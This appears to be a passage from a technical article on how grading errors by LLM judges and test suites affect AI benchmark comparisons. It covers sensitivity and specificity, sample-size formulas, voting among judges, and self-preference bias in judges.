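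Labellers and graders are likely to make the same errors when they rely on the same clue, such as a confident tone or a faulty answer key. Using one LLM's labels to measure another's grading errors therefore looks risky. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 scientific papers and found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, against 3% for pairs of people. These figures cover all criticisms, not just mistaken ones, so they are only indirect evidence of shared errors.

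Labellers judge more independently if they have something the grader lacks, such as a worked solution or the means to run the code. Rechecking only the answers on which label and grader disagree tends to push the apparent J too high, because it corrects labels that were wrong when the grader was right but leaves the shared errors in place. A random sample of the agreements needs rechecking too. Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows the labellers' own error rates can solve for the grader's true rates if the errors are independent. The labellers' error rates have to come from answers that experts have adjudicated, because a single noisy label per answer cannot reveal them.

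When a test suite for a programming problem has low measured sensitivity, either the tests or the labels used to check them may be wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, treat each suite as a grader and compare its verdicts with the existing labels on 1.72 million submissions by human contestants. They interpret low sensitivity as a sign of faulty tests. *CodeHacker* (2026) interprets it as a success, because a tougher test has exposed bad solutions that carried a "correct" label. Deciding between these interpretations requires inspecting the rejected programs. Wang and colleagues have good evidence for theirs, since only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated test cases in the original dataset, CodeContests, obeyed the rules of their problems.

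The labels are also imperfect. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site, and verified bugs in 589 (2.9%). A wider count reached 906. A weak test suite probably misses many of the same bugs. If so, the buggy programs it passes count as good programs rightly passed, which makes its measured specificity too high.

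### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some answers have no single correct grade. The machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kim and colleagues, each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Carelessness may explain some of this disagreement, but reasonable reviewers also weigh a paper's merits differently.

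In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that asking labellers to pick one verdict hides cases where more than one is reasonable. Suppose a labeller and a judge both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable verdicts on a comment. If the labeller picks "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic", the evaluator records an error even though the two agree that either verdict is reasonable. The researchers propose letting labellers select every verdict they find reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs, judges chosen with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with these fuller labels.

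The evaluator still needs a rule that turns a set of reasonable verdicts into a true outcome. One rule would fail an answer if at least half of the labellers include "fail" among the verdicts they consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, treats the cutoff as a policy decision. That seems right, since more labelling cannot settle how cautious a safety test ought to be. The evaluator should choose the rule before looking at the grader's verdicts and report how many answers were open to dispute.

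Narrower questions also reduce disagreement among labellers. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people comparing two answers agreed on 62% of overall verdicts but on 92% of verdicts about single attributes. Most of its 23 cases had already produced disagreement, so overall agreement may be higher elsewhere. An evaluator could ask labellers whether an answer contains a factual error and whether it addresses the question, then combine the replies by a stated rule.

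### Measured error rates

Three more papers give figures for different kinds of grader. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human ratings of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) includes a test of two human annotators, who judged whether the two database entries in each of 102 pairs described the same thing. *AetherCode* (2025) reports on its own test suites for competition programming.

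| Grader | Task | Se | Sp | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Multiple-choice questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.44 | Choi and colleagues |
| LLM judge | Legal questions | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | *Beyond Case Law* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on students' programs | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.37 | Jain and colleagues |
| Most of 14 LLM judges | Feedback on students' programs | above 0.96 | below 0.25 | below 0.25 | Jain and colleagues |
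| Panel of the 14 judges, four "fail" votes needed | Feedback on students' programs | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.26 | Jain and colleagues |
| Two human annotators | Matching database entries | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* |
| CodeContests test suites, worst 4,000 or so of 10,166 problems | Competition programming | 0.1 or less | 0.9 or more | −0.1 to 0.1 | Wang and colleagues |
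| AetherCode test suites | Competition programming | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | *AetherCode* |

LLM judges can be too strict or too lenient. The legal judge sometimes failed answers that were correct but underspecified, and its pass rate was 62%, compared with 72% for human graders. The judges of programming feedback were far too lenient. In *UDHRBench*, three of the four judges had more missed violations than false alarms. The ratio was about 14 to 1 or more for Fanar when its prompt contained no examples. ChatGPT had more false alarms than missed violations. These comparisons use counts, so they also depend on how many violations the set contained.

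The human annotators' J of 0.83 is close to the legal judge's, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The annotators accepted all 50 true matches but also about 17% of the 52 false ones. With so few pairs, the interval around their J is roughly ±0.1.

AetherCode's perfect score applies to the solutions that its developers collected. Its test suites may score lower on new programs, especially if the developers used the same solutions to improve the tests.

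An evaluator should look at error rates item by item where the data allow it, as the CodeContests figures show. On about 39% of the problems, the tests rejected nearly every program, good or bad. Suppose J were 0 on those problems and 0.9 on the rest. The average J would be about 0.55, and if one system's true lead were the same on both groups of problems, the measured lead would be about 55% of the true lead. Removing or repairing the broken problems would bring J back to 0.9, and an evaluator could expect to gain much less from estimating the average more precisely.

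## How many test items the comparison needs

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can work out how many items a comparison needs. Grading errors raise the number because they shrink the expected difference to J times its true size and add random variation. Multiplying the item count by 1/J² accounts only for the shrinking. In the running example, this gives a nearly correct count when the two systems are tested on separate sets of items, but one that is far too low when they are tested on the same items.

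### With a perfect grader

A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and D is A's score on an item minus B's. The average of D over many items is the true difference, Δ, and V is the variance of D across items. With n items, the standard error of the measured difference is √(V/n). In a separate design, where each system answers its own set of items, n is the number of items per system, and D is the score of an answer from A's set minus the score of one from B's.

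A difference is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ = 2.80 × √(V/n) and solving for n gives

n = z²V / Δ²

where z² is 2.80², or about 7.85. For 90% power it is about 10.5.

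V depends on the design. With separate sets, the two systems' variances add:

V = pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)

With a paired set, D is 1 or −1 on the items that only one system passes and 0 on all the others, so

V = discordance − Δ²

In the running example, V is 0.4375 for separate sets and 0.1475 for a paired set. To detect A's 5-point lead with a perfect grader, an evaluator would need about 1,374 items per system with separate sets, or about 463 shared items with a paired set.

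### The noise that grading errors add

Now consider one answer and an imperfect grader, and score the verdict as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the answer is good, the verdict averages Se and has variance Se(1 − Se). If the answer is bad, the verdict averages 1 − Sp and has variance Sp(1 − Sp). The two averages are J apart, so

verdict = J × true outcome + (1 − Sp) + error

where the error averages zero for good and bad answers alike.

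Subtracting B's verdict from A's removes the constant and leaves J × D plus the difference between two errors. The J × D part has variance J²V. If the errors on the two answers are independent given the true outcomes, their variances add. Each item brings, on average, pA + pB good answers and 2 − pA − pB bad ones, so the errors contribute

N = (pA + pB) × Se(1 − Se) + (2 − pA − pB) × Sp(1 − Sp)

and the variance of the measured difference on an item is

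V' = J²V + N

The evaluator now has to detect a difference of JΔ in data with variance V'. Putting both into the sample-size formula gives

n' = z²(J²V + N) / (J²Δ²)

and dividing by the perfect grader's n gives the multiplier:

n' / n = 1 + N / (J²V)

For the grader in the running example, Se(1 − Se) and Sp(1 − Sp) are both 0.09, so N = 2 × 0.09 = 0.18.

| | Separate sets | Paired set |
|---|---|---|
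| True variance, V | 0.4375 | 0.1475 |
| Measured variance, J²V + N | 0.4600 | 0.2744 |
| Items per system, perfect grader | 1,374 | 463 |
| Items per system, this grader | 2,257 | 1,346 |
| Multiplier | 1.64 | 2.91 |
| 1/J² | 1.56 | 1.56 |

Epidemiologists have made this kind of adjustment since the 1950s. Gullen and colleagues describe tables by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb that give a multiplier for each pair of error rates, but in the formula above the multiplier also depends on V. Assakul and Proctor (1967), in *Testing independence in two-way contingency tables with data subject to misclassification*, showed how to calculate the power that a chi-square test loses when the errors in the two classifications are independent.

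Correcting the two measured rates for known grading errors does not reduce the number of items needed, although Gullen and colleagues argued that it recovers the full power. The correction divides both the difference and its standard error by J. With 1,000 paired items in the running example, the expected lead is 4 points with a standard error of 1.66 before correction, and 5 points with a standard error of 2.07 after it. Both leads are 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the evidence that A is better is as strong as before.

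### Where 1/J² holds and where it fails

The multiplier equals 1/J² when the measured variance equals the true variance (J²V + N = V). With separate sets, this happens if both pass rates are close to 50% and Se = Sp, because the measured pass rates are then also close to 50%, and a 50% pass rate has the same variance whether or not some verdicts are wrong.

The true multiplier is also close to 1/J² near the grader's crossover, the pass rate that the grader reports correctly on average. A grader with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7 has its crossover at 75%, so 1/J² is a good guide for two systems that both pass about 75% of items. Away from the crossover, the true multiplier exceeds 1/J² if the grader's errors move the pass rates towards 50%, where variance is highest.

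The next table uses the running example's grader, separate test sets and a true lead of 5 points throughout. Only the pass rates change.

| True pass rates | Items, perfect grader | Items, this grader | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 1,566 | 2,449 | 1.56 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,374 | 2,257 | 1.64 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 1,566 | 2.29 |
| 98% and 93% | 266 | 1,149 | 4.32 |

The grader's errors add 883 items in every row, because N is 0.18 at any pass rate when Se = Sp. Comparing two strong systems with a perfect grader takes few items, because nearly all of their answers pass and the results vary little. On benchmarks that the best systems have nearly solved, most of the items are therefore needed to offset the grader's errors.

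The problem is even worse when violations are rare. Suppose one system breaks a safety rule in 1% of its answers and another in 2%, and a grader catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of harmless answers. J is 0.85, so the shortcut gives a multiplier of 1.4. The correct multiplier is 5.5, which raises the requirement from about 2,300 items per system to about 12,800. Nearly all of the noise comes from false alarms. The grader flags about 5.9% of one system's answers and 6.7% of the other's, and most of those flags are mistakes.

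The shortcut can also overestimate the number of items needed. Suppose two systems solve 1% and 2% of a set of very hard programming problems, and the tests never pass a wrong program but reject a fifth of the correct ones. Specificity is perfect and J = Se = 0.8. For rare events the variance is roughly proportional to the rate, so it is multiplied by about J. Dividing by J² to account for the smaller measured difference leaves a multiplier of about 1/J, which is 1.25 here instead of 1.56.

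The 1/J² shortcut may come from a correct formula. Fiedler derives the variance of a comparison corrected with a shared estimate of J. Its main term is V'/(nJ²), where V' is the variance of the measured item-by-item differences and so already includes the grader's noise. Replacing V' with V gives the shortcut.

### Why pairing loses more and still wins

In the running example, grading errors add 883 items to both designs. This number depends on the grader's error rates and on how many answers are good, but not on whether A and B pass the same items. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others, but not the variation from independent grading errors on the two systems' answers. The added items increase the unpaired design's 1,374 by about 64% and nearly triple the paired design's 463.

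The paired design still needs far fewer items. It saves about 910 items per system with or without grading errors, because the saving comes from the difference between the two true variances. It also gives each item to both systems, so it requires 1,346 different items in all, while separate sets would require 4,514.

An evaluator who ignored grading errors and ran 463 paired items would have a 38% chance of detecting A's lead, instead of the intended 80%. Multiplying the 463 items by 1/J² would raise the number to 724 and the chance to 54%. With a separate set of items for each system, the same shortcut would give a 78% chance, which is close enough for most purposes.

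Weaker graders require far more items. With the error rates that Choi and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 (Se = 0.84, Sp = 0.60), detecting A's 5-point lead would take about 5,900 paired items, almost 13 times as many as with a perfect grader. The shortcut would give five times as many as with a perfect grader.

These figures assume that the grader's errors on the two answers to an item are independent. If the errors always coincide on truly tied items and stay independent on the rest, as in the earlier example of a faulty test, N drops from 0.18 to 0.027, and the comparison needs about 600 items instead of 1,346. If the errors on tied items have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 970. Errors that coincide on an item where only A's answer is good raise the number of items needed, because they turn a win for A into a win for B, but they matter less in this example because the systems tie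 on 85% of items.

A pilot run avoids having to guess the correlation. The evaluator grades both systems on a sample of items and counts how often the grader passes only one of the two answers. This measured discordance, d', already includes every grading error, correlated or not, and the item count is

n' = z² × [d' − (JΔ)²] / (JΔ)²

Only J requires trusted labels. In the running example with independent errors, d' is 27.6% and the formula gives 1,346 items. A pilot of 200 items would estimate d' to within about 6 percentage points, which puts the required number between about 1,050 and 1,650. Planning for the upper part of that range would be prudent.

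### Benchmarks of a fixed size

Many evaluators cannot add items, because they are using a published benchmark or because each item is expensive to write. For them, grading errors raise the smallest true difference that the comparison can detect with 80% power. Solving the sample-size formula for Δ gives

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √(V'/n) / J

With 1,000 paired items and discordance as in the running example, the smallest detectable difference is about 3.4 points for a perfect grader and 5.8 points for the grader with J = 0.8. With separate sets of 1,000 items, it rises from about 5.9 to 7.5 points. The smallest detectable difference grows by only the square root of the item multiplier, so the increase looks smaller than the increase in items, but both describe the same loss.

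Researchers running a medical trial faced this problem after they had finished enrolling patients. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 2,512 hospital patients to usual care or to a programme that prompted their doctors to discuss the goals of treatment. The outcome was whether the patient's records documented such a discussion within 30 days. The researchers had planned to use a language model to find the discussions, but their original sample-size calculation did not account for its mistakes.

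They then tested the model on 159 patients whose records people had read in full. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the model had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 89.2%, so J was 0.72. If 33.5% of patients in usual care had a documented discussion, the trial could have detected a difference as small as 5.4 percentage points with perfect measurement, compared with 7.6 points with the model's errors.

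To get back to 5.4 points with the same model, the trial would have needed nearly 5,000 patients, almost twice as many. The 1/J² rule gives almost the same answer, as it should here, because the trial compared two separate groups and the model's crossover of 38% is close to the rates the researchers expected.

Benchmarks graded by an LLM judge appear to detect only large differences between systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of at least 42 AI systems. When one judge picked the better of two answers on a benchmark of 500 items, a difference in win rate had to reach about 10 points to be significant. Anand also collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and 37 were smaller than the limit. This comparison is only approximate, because those papers used other judges and other items. The limits are set at 1.96 standard errors, with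 no allowance for power, so a test would miss a true difference of exactly that size half the time. For 80% power, the 10-point limit would rise to about 14 points.

Going from 500 items to 805 lowered Anand's limit only from 10.1 points to 9.8. If item sampling were the only source of noise, the limit would have fallen to about 8. Most of the remaining noise came from judges that disagreed about particular systems, and adding items cannot average this out with only one judge. Adding a second judge lowered the limit at 805 items to 7.1 points. The formulas in this section leave out this disagreement because they assume that the grader has the same error rates on both systems.

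### More items, a better grader or more grades

An evaluator who can change the design can recover the lost power in three ways. The table compares them for a 5-point lead in the paired version of the running example. Each item produces two answers, so the number of grades is at least twice the number of items.

| Design | Items | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 463 | 926 |
| One grade per answer, Se = Sp = 0.9 | 1,346 | 2,692 |
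| One grade per answer, Se = Sp = 0.95 | 831 | 1,662 |
| Majority of three independent grades, each with Se = Sp = 0.9 | 655 | 3,930 |

Halving the grader's error rates saves about 500 items and 1,000 grades. This is probably the best option when possible, and it may take little effort. Anand graded the same prompts from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with both a generic 0-to-5 rubric and the benchmark's own template, which has a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers for some subjects. Using the benchmark's template reduced the number of judges needed for a conventional standard of reliability from 18 to 3.

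People can also check part of the grader's work. In the medical trial, they reviewed only the passages that the language model had flagged, which removed its false positives. A lower threshold raised the estimated sensitivity to 92.6%, and the smallest detectable difference fell to 5.7 points, close to what perfect measurement would give. The checking took 34 hours, compared with an estimated 2,000 or more for reading the records in the usual way.

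The same approach suits safety tests with rare violations. In the earlier example, the grader caught 90% of violations and flagged 5% of harmless answers, so the comparison needed about 12,800 items per system. If people reviewed every flagged answer and recognised every false alarm, about 2,600 items per system would be enough, and the reviewers would read only about 320 answers.

Taking the majority of three grades raises Se and Sp from 0.9 to 0.972 if the grades are independent. The majority is right when all three grades are right (0.9³ = 0.729) or exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243). J rises to 0.944, and the comparison needs fewer than half as many items but 46% more grades. Three grades per answer are cheaper overall if preparing an item and running both systems on it costs more than about 1.8 times as much as one grade. That is likely for long programming tasks graded by an LLM,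 but less likely for short questions graded by experts.

### "Don't label twice"

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to use a fixed budget of noisy human labels to find out which of two binary classifiers, such as programs that mark comments as toxic or harmless, is more accurate. They proved that, for a large enough budget, one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than a majority vote over several labels on each of fewer items. They also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and other settings, and one label per item was consistently best.

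The simplest argument for labeling more items, rather than collecting three labels per item, compares the two gains. If each label is right with probability q, the expected measured gap is 2q − 1 times the true gap, which is the attenuation formula for equal error rates. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies this factor by at most 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many items divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, so the extra items help more. The full proof uses large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the probability of a wrong ranking falls as the test set grows.

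The theorem requires that labels be right more often than not and that their errors not favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception when unlabelled items are expensive, which is the trade-off between items and grades described above. Another exception is when an evaluator wants an accurate score for one classifier instead of a ranking.

When two classifiers are tested on the same comment, one label determines whether each is right. If both gave the same output, a wrong label changes both scores equally and the gap stays the same. But when two AI systems write their own answers, the grader marks each answer separately, so a grading error can make one system appear to win an item on which they truly tie.

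If A and B were binary classifiers with the running example's true outcomes, and the labels were 90% accurate, the comparison would need about 730 items with one label per item, or about 520 items and 1,560 labels using the majority of three labels per item. With one label per item, it would need 1.57 times as many items as with perfect labels, so the 1/J² rule works well here even though the design is paired. The rule therefore suits a yes-or-no benchmark with a noisy answer key much better than one with separately graded answers.

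With separate grades, one grade per answer is usually, but not always, the best use of a grading budget. Suppose A leads B by 1 point, they truly differ on only 4% of items, and Se = Sp = 0.9 as before. One grade per answer would require about 25,200 items and 50,400 grades, while a majority of three would require about 7,900 items and 47,600 grades. When two systems are nearly identical, almost all of the noise comes from the grader, and voting removes most of it. For this grader, a majority of three requires fewer items and fewer grades when V is below about 0.05.

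### Repeated grades often share their errors

How much voting helps depends on how independent the grading errors are. Rerunning an LLM judge can correct a random error, but an error caused by misinterpreting an answer will probably recur. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because about a quarter of the questions produced most of the differing verdicts.

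On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50. But a judge's usual verdict can still be wrong. The two judges' usual verdicts agreed on only 76% of the questions, so on the rest, either one judge usually chose the wrong answer or the two answers were equally good. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers similar in quality, and pairs with a clearer difference would probably produce fewer reversals.

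Taking the majority of three grades helps much less when the grades share errors. Suppose a judge has an error rate of 10%, always misjudging the same 8% of answers and making random mistakes on the rest. It would change about 4% of its verdicts when run again, close to the 5% that *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats as typical for Claude and Gemini models judging safety. A majority of three would reduce its error rate only from 10% to 8.1%. If the judge's errors on A's and B's answers were independent, the comparison in the running example would then need about 1,130 items and 6,800 grades. With three fully independent grades per answer, it would need 655 items.

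Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether each second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

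effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation]

The result is 2.2 for nine judges and 1.7 for three, and with this correlation it could not exceed 2.6 however many judges were added. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of language problems, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. An evaluator needs trusted labels to identify the best judge, but a calibration set already contains them.

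Other evidence is more favourable to voting, though the gains are modest. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote across LLMs raised their agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A majority vote across the human coders had a similar effect, at 0.08.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares using a better grader with collecting more grades. The graders had to predict which of two chatbot responses containing ads people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. A majority vote of eight LLM judges not trained for the task matched the human choice about half the time. A single small model trained on human preferences did significantly better, both when the ads were labelled and when they were not.

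The evaluator can measure how much voting helps by collecting several verdicts on each answer in the calibration set and calculating Se and Sp for the majority verdict. Those two rates go into the sample-size formula without any assumption that the repeats are independent. The judge does have to grade the answer anew each time, however. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were at first exact copies, because the service that carried the requests had stored the judge's earlier responses and returned those. An evaluator who missed this would conclude that the judge was perfectly consistent and would pay for votes that added no information.

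### Checking the number by simulation

A short simulation can check the formula and handle designs that it does not cover. Lee, Kross and colleagues ran one for their trial with 10,000 repetitions per setting, and the results agreed closely with their calculated power. For a paired comparison of two AI systems, the steps are:

1. Assign each of n items at random to one of the four true outcomes, using the expected shares. In the running example, these are 60% both pass, 10% only A passes, 5% only B passes and 25% both fail.
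2. Draw a verdict for each answer. A good answer passes with probability Se, and a bad one passes with probability 1 − Sp.
3. Calculate the difference between the two measured pass rates and its paired standard error, and record whether the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 1,346 items and Se = Sp = 0.9, the share of significant runs should be within about one percentage point of 80%. To test the code, the evaluator can set both the A-only and B-only shares to 7.5%, which makes the true difference zero. About 5% of the runs should then be significant, however poor the grader is.

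The evaluator can explore other assumptions by changing the second step. Drawing one random number per item, instead of one per answer, simulates a grader whose two verdicts always agree when the systems truly tie. Giving some items a much lower sensitivity than others simulates a benchmark with faulty tests. Simulation is also safer than the formula when violations are very rare, because the formula uses a normal approximation that is unreliable when a test contains only a few violations.

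## Checking that the grader errs equally on both systems

The item counts above apply only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. If it doesn't, the measured lead may be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, and a longer test will not correct this error.

Let SeA and SpA be the grader's rates on A's answers, and SeB and SpB its rates on B's, so that JB = SeB + SpB − 1. If the grader treated A's answers exactly as it treats B's, the expected difference would be JB × Δ, as before. But it passes A's good answers at a rate that is higher by SeA − SeB, and these make up a share pA of A's answers. It passes A's bad answers at a rate that is lower by SpA − SpB, and these make up the remaining 1 − pA. Including both adjustments gives

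Δ' = JB × Δ + pA × (SeA − SeB) − (1 − pA) × (SpA − SpB)

Suppose systems A and B both truly pass 70% of items. The grader's specificity is 0.9 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.92 for A and 0.88 for B. The first and last terms are zero, so A appears to lead by 0.7 × 0.04, or 2.8 percentage points. The next table shows how often a paired test would call this difference significant if each system truly passes 7.5% of items that the other fails and the grader's errors are independent.

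| Shared items | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 250 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 4,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | over 99% |

With equal error rates, the chance would be about 5% in every row. Here it rises because the standard error shrinks as the test grows, while the false lead stays at 2.8 points.

Unequal error rates can also hide a real lead. In the running example, A's 5-point lead is expected to measure 4 points with equal error rates. If the grader's sensitivity were 5.7 points lower on A's answers than on B's, the expected measured lead would be zero. With a weaker grader whose J on B's answers is 0.4, a gap of 2.9 points would be enough, because a lower J shrinks the measured lead but not the error caused by unequal rates.

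A grader can have the same J on both systems and still favour one of them. For example, it might be slightly lenient towards A, with Se = 0.92 and Sp = 0.88, and slightly strict towards B, with Se = 0.88 and Sp = 0.92. J is 0.8 for both, but A would score 4 percentage points higher than B whenever their true pass rates are equal. If the grader is instead more accurate on both the good and bad answers of one system, the effects partly cancel, because passing more good answers raises that system's score and passing fewer bad ones lowers it.

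The pass rate determines which gap in the grader's error rates between the two systems matters more. In a safety test where 98% of A's answers are harmless, a 2-point gap in the false alarm rate changes the measured difference by almost 2 points, while a 10-point gap in the share of violations caught changes it by only 0.2 points.

### Judges that favour a family, a length or a style

An LLM judge may be more lenient towards answers from its own model or model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this with pass-or-fail verdicts that a program could check. Twelve models each judged answers from all twelve. The tasks came from IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which the judges predicted whether code would pass each unit test. For each judge,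 the researchers divided its false-pass rate on its own answers by its false-pass rate on answers from unrelated models.

On LiveCodeBench, this ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four of the twelve judges showed no clear effect. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.

A large ratio can correspond to a small number of points. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of the failed tests in other systems' code and 20% of those in its own, and its own code failed 10% of tests, the extra leniency would add only 1.9 points to its score. Pombal and colleagues measured the effect in points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by more than 4 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11, while the Llama judges showed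 no strong self-preference. These figures are less certain than those from the programmatic tests because the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five LLMs.

Judges that choose the better of two answers can show the same tendency. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments by having judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families. No judge saw its own answers, because a smaller model from its family wrote them instead. Each judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other three judges gave them.

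This measure compares different judges on the same family's answers, to separate favouritism from answer quality. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mixes the two. It gave a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and about zero for the Yi judge, largely because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The first measure gave 7.6 points for both. Adjusting for the verdicts of two human annotators, who did not know which model wrote each answer, barely changed the overall effect, although they agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

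Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

Other experiments found little favouritism, or a bias in the opposite direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on a scale where 0 means no preference. Eight favoured their own answers, nine scored them lower and three were close to zero. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat at +0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −0.23. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after removing differences in question difficulty and answer quality. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), in which judges followed a rubric, also found none. Its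 judges based on 5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers an average score of 0.874, compared with 0.886 for the answers of its rival, Sonnet 5. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge from A's family helps A, or assume the size of the effect.

A judge's preference for length or style makes it err unequally on two systems only if their answers differ in length or style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges preferred an expanded version of an answer to the original. On a scale where 0 means no preference, a Llama judge scored +0.44 and a Claude judge −0.12, so the same padding would help a system with one judge and hurt it with the other. Longer answers are sometimes better, so measuring a judge's error requires comparing its choices with trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) did this on a deliberately difficult subset of the LLMBar benchmark, where the longer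 answer was better in 13% of pairs but the judge chose it in 40%.

### Unequal rates without favouritism

When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one, it may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On questions from the benchmark MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, and for other models' wrong answers just as often. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general unreliability on these questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

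A grader that treats two systems alike can still have different error rates for them. This happens if it makes more mistakes on some items than on others and the systems pass different items. In the next example, half the items are easy to grade and half are hard, and within each half the grader has the same error rates for both systems.

| | Easy half | Hard half | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's Se and Sp | 0.95 | 0.75 | |
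| A's true pass rate | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B's true pass rate | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| A's reported pass rate | 86% | 50% | 68% |
| B's reported pass rate | 72.5% | 57.5% | 65% |

The systems are equally good, but A appears to lead by 3 points. A's 15-point lead on the easy half shrinks only to 13.5 points because J is 0.9 there, while B's 15-point lead on the hard half shrinks to 7.5 because J is 0.5. Over all items, the grader's sensitivity is 0.88 for A and 0.86 for B, and its specificity is 0.78 for A and 0.83 for B. These rates differ only because more of A's good answers are in the easy half and more of its bad answers are in the hard half.

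If B passed 69% of the hard items instead of 65%, it would be 2 points better than A, but the grader would score A 2 points higher. Hiding the systems' names would not change this, because the grader never used them.

Grading errors can cluster on a few criteria. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checked answers against 130 checklist lines and made 25 of its 85 errors on five of them. If one system tends to fail on those five lines and another does not, the judge's error rates for the two systems will differ. Automated tests can have the same problem when they accept only one output format and one system uses it more often than the other.

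Judges that lack an answer key tend to penalise systems stronger than themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions, marking the others against one model's answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Each model used as a judge inflated the scores of less accurate models by accepting mistakes it shared with them, and lowered the scores of more accurate models by rejecting their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

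The effect can be large. Suppose the judge can answer 80% of the questions correctly. A stronger system answers those and another 15% correctly, while a weaker system gets 60% right, all of them questions the judge can also answer. If each system gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge would score the stronger system at 83% and the weaker one at 72%, reducing a true lead of 35 points to 11. A new system graded by an older, weaker judge may well lose points this way.

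A reliable answer key should reduce the problem. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. With high-quality reference answers, a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with people more closely than the larger GPT-4o did with LLM-written ones.

### A comparison that came out backwards

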